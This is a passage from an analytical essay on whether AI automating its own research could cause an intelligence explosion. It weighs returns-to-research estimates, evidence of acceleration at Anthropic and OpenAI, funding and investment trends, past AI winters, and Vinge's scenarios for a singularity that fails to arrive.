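A further correction lowers every estimate, because in a software explosion AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the measured ratio must be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to 0.4 to 0.6, and even the faster efficiency estimate no longer implies an explosion. Whether this correction is right depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute.

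Without it, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before, based on the averages Chan and colleagues calculate across the three fields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI does all the research, that the ratio stays constant, and that nothing else slows progress.

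The timing also depends on an unusually high value of λ, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and also inspired one another. Jones's model caps λ at 1. If the ratio stays the same, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.6 lengthens them to about 37. Progress would still accelerate, but governments and companies would have up to about twice as long to notice.

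The equation also may not apply to AI research at all. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Under the equation, an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, but in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

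### Can extra researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how well labour can substitute for compute. (Tadepalli's σ concerned substitution between tasks.) If σ is above 1, a lab with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up by adding researchers, and only the returns ratio matters. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

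The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the regression estimates how strongly the labs responded by using more compute per employee. They responded strongly, with an estimated σ of 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

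But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. The compute for one experiment of that size became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help either, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the models they have to keep up with in the same proportion.

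Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute most labs spent on research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the lab spent on training, a ratio the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the salaries are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar across such checks.

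The dispute is mainly about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and AI might get better at this, but some techniques have benefits that appear only at large scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers, which would be far more informative than 27 rows of company data.

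Even a compute bottleneck would leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, it falls to twice the original speed when σ is 0.5.

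### What METR found at Anthropic

A different approach is to examine from inside a company whether its progress has accelerated. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

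The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

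OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own version of the same index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any recent change.

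METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff attributed most of AI's effect to AI assisting people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

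Staff also reported being about twelve times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* traces this figure to informal polls and interviews. Such self-reports can be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work. If the twelvefold figure were right, something other than staff time would have to be holding research back, because progress has only doubled.

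Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times as new information arrived, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His point is fair, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement on a very important question.

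Anthropic's own public report in August had been more cautious, acknowledging a significant speed-up from AI but putting it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

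A doubling of speed is strong evidence that AI can accelerate AI research, but much weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop. If AI tools doubled the pace of research once and then gave no further speedup, progress would stay at twice the old rate, and a year of data would look much like the first year of an explosion. Telling the two apart requires growth rates over several generations of AI, with compute held constant. Anthropic's training compute didn't grow faster than before, but a self-sustaining loop would have to accelerate even if compute didn't grow at all. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not reached that point, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

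### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. The estimated share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

Even if accurate, the 26 percent figure is a poor measure of speed. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps people with the rest, which seems to account for most of the acceleration METR measured. The increase from 1 to 26 percent in five months is more striking than the level. If AI soon led nearly all of the work, the speed at which people work would no longer determine how fast research moves.

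OpenAI measures something more concrete, the share of research tasks that its agents finish without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the success rate in October at 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varies greatly with the type of task:

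| Task at OpenAI | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Completing tasks is also different from carrying out a research programme. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, initial-training staff said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The change is small,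 but sceptics consider coming up with ideas the hardest part of research to automate.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough inference from a hypothetical question, but it is far below twelvefold and closer to the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic.

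Usage has grown much faster than any of these measures of benefit. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. In its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with figures such as the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

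### Reasons to expect less

AI still struggles with research judgement, planning experiments and writing good software, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone uses it on a larger scale. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

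Benchmarks can miss such weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that success on a benchmark doesn't always make people more productive in practice. This matters for the acceleration at Anthropic because the company's index concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR lists that focus among the reasons its estimate might be too high. AI research includes some tasks of this kind, since an agent training a model can often check within hours whether a change helped. It also includes work that no test can check, such as deciding which result in a report is the important one.

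Ord gave related reasons for doubt in an interview in July 2026. He thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He said coding may not be what limits AI research. Someone also has to choose which experiments to run, notice the important conceptual problems and invent new kinds of system, and Ord saw little sign of AI doing this. He also said the largest recent gains were in tasks where a computer can check the answer. An AI learning to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even if AI could replace every human research skill, he thought progress might level off as research gets harder.

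Some later evidence weakens Ord's first argument. It includes the insights that OpenAI's staff credited to Codex, and experiments cited by Chan and colleagues in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But choosing among existing ideas is different from inventing a new approach. Ord's argument about rising difficulty is harder to test, because it concerns what would happen after full automation.

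### Forecasts

METR's assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Its own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

The forecasts with the shortest timelines extend recent trends. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast depends on Claude's share of the work continuing to rise quickly, but the last tasks left for people may well be the hardest.

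Chan and colleagues extrapolate a different trend, the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. This length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If that pace continues, AI will be able to carry out research projects that take an expert several months by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative but think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

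Ord expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2038 for AI that could transform the world and an 80 percent interval from about three years to more than a hundred. He argues that even if task lengths keep doubling on schedule, nobody knows what length would amount to AGI, and AI may still lack abilities that no current benchmark measures. He also thinks growth in computing power may slow and AI may need new conceptual breakthroughs.

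These dates are for different events, and the forecasters disagree less than the dates suggest. In July Ord could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months, though he thought a later date more likely. AI could also lead most of Anthropic's research in 2027 without transforming the world until 2038. For that to happen, something would have to hold AI back for about a decade after it took over most of its own development. The obvious candidate is a shortage of compute, which could easily explain a long delay if σ is well below 1. If σ is above 1, the delay would have to come from weak returns to research or from skills that AI learns slowly.

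## Research funding as a condition

AI research could meet every technical condition for an intelligence explosion and still stall for lack of funds. It needs money for researchers, chips for their experiments, and data centres to train AI systems and run them for customers. Better systems bring in more revenue, which makes investors and lenders willing to supply more money.

This loop was easy to see in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company, after announcing its fastest cloud growth in four years. Amazon raised its planned spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, and investors approved because its cloud revenue was accelerating. Meta's shares fell nearly 8 percent after it combined a weak sales forecast with almost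 $700 billion in future spending commitments. A Wells Fargo analyst said that 12 to 18 months earlier, investors had mostly cared how much a company could spend. Financing depends on what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations can change much faster than the technology.

### What a cut would do

In Jones's equation, the speed of progress is proportional to research input raised to the power λ. If the input represents everything a research budget buys and λ is 0.6, the illustrative value from the earlier examples, halving the budget reduces the pace to 0.5^0.6, or about 66 percent, of its original level. Cutting the budget by nine-tenths reduces the pace to 25 percent. With λ = 1, halving the budget halves the pace, and with λ = 1.40, the value Chan and colleagues use, it reduces the pace to 38 percent.

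Those figures apply immediately after the cut. Later effects depend on whether the budget starts growing again. Suppose people do the research, their budget has been doubling every year, and a crash halves it once. If the budget then resumes doubling, it will always be one year behind its old schedule. Progress will eventually settle one year behind too, because the slowdown leaves more easy ideas to find, which helps the pace recover. Permanently slower budget growth delays progress more, because the gap widens every year.

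Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how wide it could get. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only input. Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given that, the model implies

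growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

The model also predicts that, with algorithms held fixed, the time horizon plotted against training compute should be a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups, and 95 percent after a correction for how well each model's training had used its compute. However, the lines flattened a little at the top, and two families are a very small sample. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive.

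Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays are longer still, and even AI that can complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

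The forecast dates are already outdated, since the time horizon has recently been growing faster than the study assumed. METR's findings at Anthropic are a more serious problem for the model, because progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, but the model leaves out METR's main explanation, that AI is doing more of the work. It treats compute as the only bottleneck, which rules out a software explosion by assumption. The forecast is a reasonable guide if that assumption holds. Human researchers would then matter little, since halving the growth of compute still slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent when Whitfill and colleagues added them to the model.

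### Present spending

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of five American companies at up to $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough*, which covers a slightly different group, gives $450 billion for 2025, $900 billion for 2026, and a forecast of $1.4 trillion for 2027.

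The companies have promised far more for later years. In October Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese news report. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is a poor guide to spending in any single year because some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. It also includes items that have little to do with data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware.

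People often compare spending on this scale with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress, gives the costs of both, along with those of the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s.

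| Programme | Years of funding | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Share of US GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 | $22 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 14 | $98 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research | 35 | $118 billion | 0.1% |

Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of US GDP, than Manhattan and Apollo combined. In their peak years, those two programs together took 0.8 percent of GDP. The companies' $828 billion is between 2.5 and 3 percent of today's GDP of somewhat over $30 trillion. Part of this money pays for warehouses, rockets and data centres abroad, but the comparison would hold even if only half of it went to AI in the United States. The purposes differ more than the sums do. Nearly everything the Manhattan Project bought was for making a bomb, whereas many of the new data centres will be used mainly to answer customers'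 questions.

Big technology companies used to pay for such things out of their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, the capital spending of all of the five except Microsoft exceeded the cash from their operations (negative free cash flow). The largest companies have borrowed more than $400 billion this year, according to Mint. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, explains that other companies do much of the borrowing. A developer that holds a long lease signed by Google can borrow against it and build the data centre before Google pays anything. The technology companies could in theory renegotiate such leases, which would leave the developers with the debt.

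AI revenue is far from covering this spending. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centres need to bring in $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get $3.6 trillion at most. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts the combined AI revenue of Microsoft and Amazon at $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against roughly $400 billion of capital spending. The build-out will therefore need outside money for years, though the gap doesn't show that the investment is a mistake, because a young, fast-growing industry will look bad on this measure.

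### The fall in AI shares

In autumn 2026 investors became less willing to supply that money. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5 percent in its worst day since April 2025, and the seven biggest technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*.

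The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall in tech stocks partly to the Democrats' recent victory in the midterm elections. Investors expected the party to slow the construction of data centres, which are unpopular with people who live near them. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Investors also doubted that AI would earn back its cost and worried that smaller data-centre companies could not keep borrowing at higher interest rates.

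Shares fell more sharply when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, briefly lost its chief executive to a scandal and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The Nasdaq dropped 10 percent in the week of the sale, its steepest weekly fall since 2020 (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). By 25 November Anthropic's shares traded just below $75, down from $83 at listing. An analyst in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) called Nvidia's troubles a sideshow and blamed interest rates. On 4 December shares fell again after news that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*.

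When its share price falls, a company like Amazon can still spend what its shops and cloud business bring in. Companies that constantly need new money, such as the data-centre operator CoreWeave, suffer first. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record in November. AI developers that spend more than they earn are exposed in the same way.

Croucher argues that AI can thrive while many of the companies financing it falter, and the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s gives this some support. Telecommunications companies put about $500 billion into networks in those years. By 2001 only a few percent of the fibre in the United States was in use, and several of the biggest companies soon collapsed, yet the cables later carried the internet's traffic. But fibre stays useful for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Anyone who bought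 data centres cheaply after a crash would get lasting buildings and power connections but would soon need to replace the chips.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. The first began in 1966, when a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of its funding stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved little of what it had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also moved its money towards projects with clear military uses.

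Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Levin and Maas note in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what people would now call AGI. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending.

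The cuts closed research groups and pushed people into other fields, but research continued. Backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, became widely known in 1986. By 1989 a neural network could read handwritten postcodes, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. It is hard to say how much sooner such results would have come with more money, because the cuts followed failures and the field was short of ideas worth funding when the money stopped.

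Computing power kept improving through both AI winters because businesses, households and later video-game players paid for it by buying chips, while AI budgets never had. Neural networks eventually benefited. Spending on AI now funds much of the improvement in chips. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than twice the figure of a year before, and most of it came from AI. A third winter would therefore slow the improvement of chips as well as the research that uses them.

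### When a crash programme can work

In 2020, Levin and Maas examined the conditions under which a government could reach AGI quickly by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They argue that this depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into tasks such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, which engineers could work on at the same time. The Manhattan Project built plants for two bomb fuels because nobody was sure which would work.

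Levin and Maas call the stage at which money can finish the development of AGI a "runway". AI research might still be approaching its runway, might already be on it, or might never have one, if AGI depends on a single cheap discovery that nobody could plan. They thought the first most likely. They saw DARPA's programme in the 1980s as a sprint by an agency that wrongly believed it had reached the runway. The federal energy research in Stine's comparison suggests that money can also fail for another reason. It cost more in total than Apollo, but people generally consider it less successful, and Stine points out that it had many goals, which sometimes conflicted.

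To tell whether AI has reached the runway, Levin and Maas suggest looking for a clear list of sub-problems, a known relation between spending and results, several approaches that researchers can try in parallel, and quick feedback from experiments. AI research now has some of these. The straight lines that Whitfill and colleagues found give a rough relation between compute and results, and many experiments give quick feedback. It still lacks a clear list of sub-problems, as Ord's doubts about conceptual breakthroughs suggest.

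Levin and Maas also proposed watching how well-informed people spend their money. In 2020 no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They inferred that nobody with access to the facts thought AGI was close enough to reach through an all-out effort. They estimated that an effort the size of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year and thought the private sector effectively could not afford it. Amazon alone is now spending nearly three times that amount.

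By their own test, then, the build-out is evidence that the runway has appeared. It is weaker evidence than they might have hoped for. A company that builds data centres to sell cloud services needs to believe only that customers will pay, and investors can be as wrong as DARPA was. The build-out also changes what a government could contribute. With λ = 0.6, doubling all present research input would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. If that meant matching the companies' capital spending, it would cost another 2.5 to 3 percent of GDP, at least six times the peak burden of the Manhattan Project. A state could probably achieve more by pooling the companies' chips or by overriding local objections to construction, and any proposal for an "AGI Manhattan Project" should be judged on those powers as much as on its budget. (Vinge's remarks about prizes and government money concern cheap access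 to space, not AI.)

### Necessity and timing

Funding is necessary until AI systems can do most of the research, and nobody knows how much more money it will take to build them. A funding cut is more likely to delay such systems than to prevent them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year, though their data are consistent with anything from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If funding fell by 90 percent and algorithms improved at a quarter of the estimated pace, they would take roughly seven years to make up for the cut. This calculation leaves out cheaper chips, which would shorten the wait, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lengthen it.

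Once AI does all the research, how much funding matters depends on whether progress can accelerate on the existing chips. If it can, funding affects only the timing. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, halving the number of chips slows progress to 66 percent of its former pace at every level of capability, which moves the asymptote from 5 years away to about 7.6.

If progress on a fixed stock of chips slows instead, only continually rising investment can maintain the pace, and investment cannot keep rising at its present rate for long. Spending roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Five more doublings would take it from 2.5 or 3 percent of US GDP to nearly all of GDP, unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

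## Ways a singularity might fail to arrive

A singularity could fail to arrive even if investors kept funding it and no government tried to stop it. Vernor Vinge expected one, but he distrusted single grand predictions, including his own. He described several possible futures and listed the signs that would show which one was under way. Readers can therefore compare his accounts of failure with what has happened since.

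### Vinge's accounts of failure

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) considered that a single neuron might compute far more than most researchers assumed. The computers of the time might then have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a human brain, a gap that would take about 66 years to close if computing power doubled every two years. In that case, or if machines could not think at all, chip performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

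He later gave a different explanation. At a computing conference in April, Vinge (2005) suggested that the best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on:

effectiveness = k·log(hardware)

Under this rule, every doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount to what software can do. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million brings the same gain as going from a million to a billion, so exponential progress in chips gives only linear progress in software. In a talk, Vinge (2005) described this as Murphy's law beating Moore's law, and imagined programmers building on code accumulated over thousands of years.

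In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) turned these ideas into a scenario he called the Age of Failed Dreams. It begins when people never learn to write software that makes full use of better hardware. Ever larger projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then have little reason to buy more advanced chips, so manufacturers slow down, even though they have not reached a physical limit. Research on chip materials stalls in turn, partly because it needs new generations of computers. By 2040 in this scenario, the singularity's enthusiasts are old and it still has not arrived.

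### The symptoms so far

Vinge offered these symptoms as signs of the Age of Failed Dreams, a future he thought less likely than a singularity. If they are absent, that is evidence against that future, not against his overall forecast.

| Symptom | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip performance levels off | No, though each advance takes far more research than it used to |
| Creating software remains a job for engineers | Less and less at the leading AI companies, where AI writes most of the code and people direct and check it |
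| Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly | Open |
| Attempts at total automation end in disaster | Open |
| Demand for advanced chips weakens | No, it has soared |
| Materials research stalls for lack of new computers | No clear sign of it |
| Storage and other simple, regular hardware stagnates last | Impossible to test until something stagnates |
| Software becomes more bloated and brings less benefit | True of some AI methods, which use enormous computing power for small gains |
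| Inventions that people could make but don't pile up | Nobody can count them |
| AI and molecular assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom) both elude development | AI is advancing quickly, but nobody has built a general assembler |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, close to the date in Vinge's 1993 scenario, but mainly because of heat rather than the difficulty of design. Manufacturers got around the problem by putting more processors on each chip.

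Demand for hardware has stayed strong, which is the clearest break in the chain. BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US* reports that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of Nvidia's chips, took in 36.8 percent more revenue in January 2026 than a year earlier. The Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* (2026) reports that demand for AI hardware helped Taiwan's economy grow at an annualised 15 percent in the first quarter. A collapse in investment could still produce the weak demand Vinge described, but the cause would be a lack of profit rather than a lack of working software.

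The record on failed projects is harder to judge. Vinge's examples included billion-dollar systems at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the 2007 talk. Another failure followed in 2011, when the British government announced it would dismantle a national health-records programme on which it had spent billions of pounds. Vinge also feared that a bug in a fully automatic system might steer a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Nothing like that has happened, though two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down. These cases don't show whether failures are getting worse or there is just more software to fail.

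Vinge's chain goes wrong mainly because it assumes people would have to write the software themselves. Modern AI systems learn most of what they do from data. Vinge had seen this possibility in the April 2005 talk, where he listed neural networks and programming by training as features of a world approaching a singularity, and thought hardware might at last be good enough for them. He also expected the Age of Failed Dreams to leave behind superb audio-visual entertainment and huge databases that no software could properly exploit. But chips designed for video games and huge collections of text became two of the main ingredients of language models.

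### Diminishing returns to compute

Vinge's logarithmic rule has held up better than the rest of his account. The charts OpenAI released with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, showed that each equal gain in accuracy on a mathematics competition required multiplying compute by the same factor. This is the relationship Vinge proposed, though the charts show it for only one model on one test.

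In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord finds similarly poor returns in the "scaling laws" that persuaded AI companies to build ever larger models. Researchers train a model on text, test how well it predicts the next word in text it has not seen, and measure its error. In data that OpenAI published in 2020, the error followed

error = k·C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Halving the error therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In the same data, the error also halved with about 2,000 times as much text or 8,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), when that input was the limiting one. Later results from DeepMind were slightly worse than such a formula predicts. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that companies had already achieved one millionfold increase, that the next halving would need another,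 and that the one after that was probably out of reach.

However, prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. By the formula, an increase of that size lowers the error by only 19 percent, yet users noticed large improvements.

Three trends have made these increases affordable. Ord uses estimates from Epoch AI that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together they multiply "effective compute" by 12 every year. If chips get 1.3 times cheaper a year, most of the fourfold growth has to come from companies spending more. The time needed for another halving of the error depends on which trends continue:

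| What happens | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 12-fold | 5.6 |
| Spending stops growing | 3.9-fold | 10 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 4-fold | 10 |
| Training compute stops growing | 3-fold | 12.6 |
| Spending and algorithms both stop | 1.3-fold | 53 |

Newer estimates are more favourable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At those rates, the error would halve in about four years.

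The table treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, which is probably too optimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. If such advances brought nothing without growing compute, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.14-fold, and halving the error would take more than a century. That is a worst case, based partly on extrapolation and on a period that ended before reasoning models appeared. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, slower compute growth would have much of its effect on algorithms within months.

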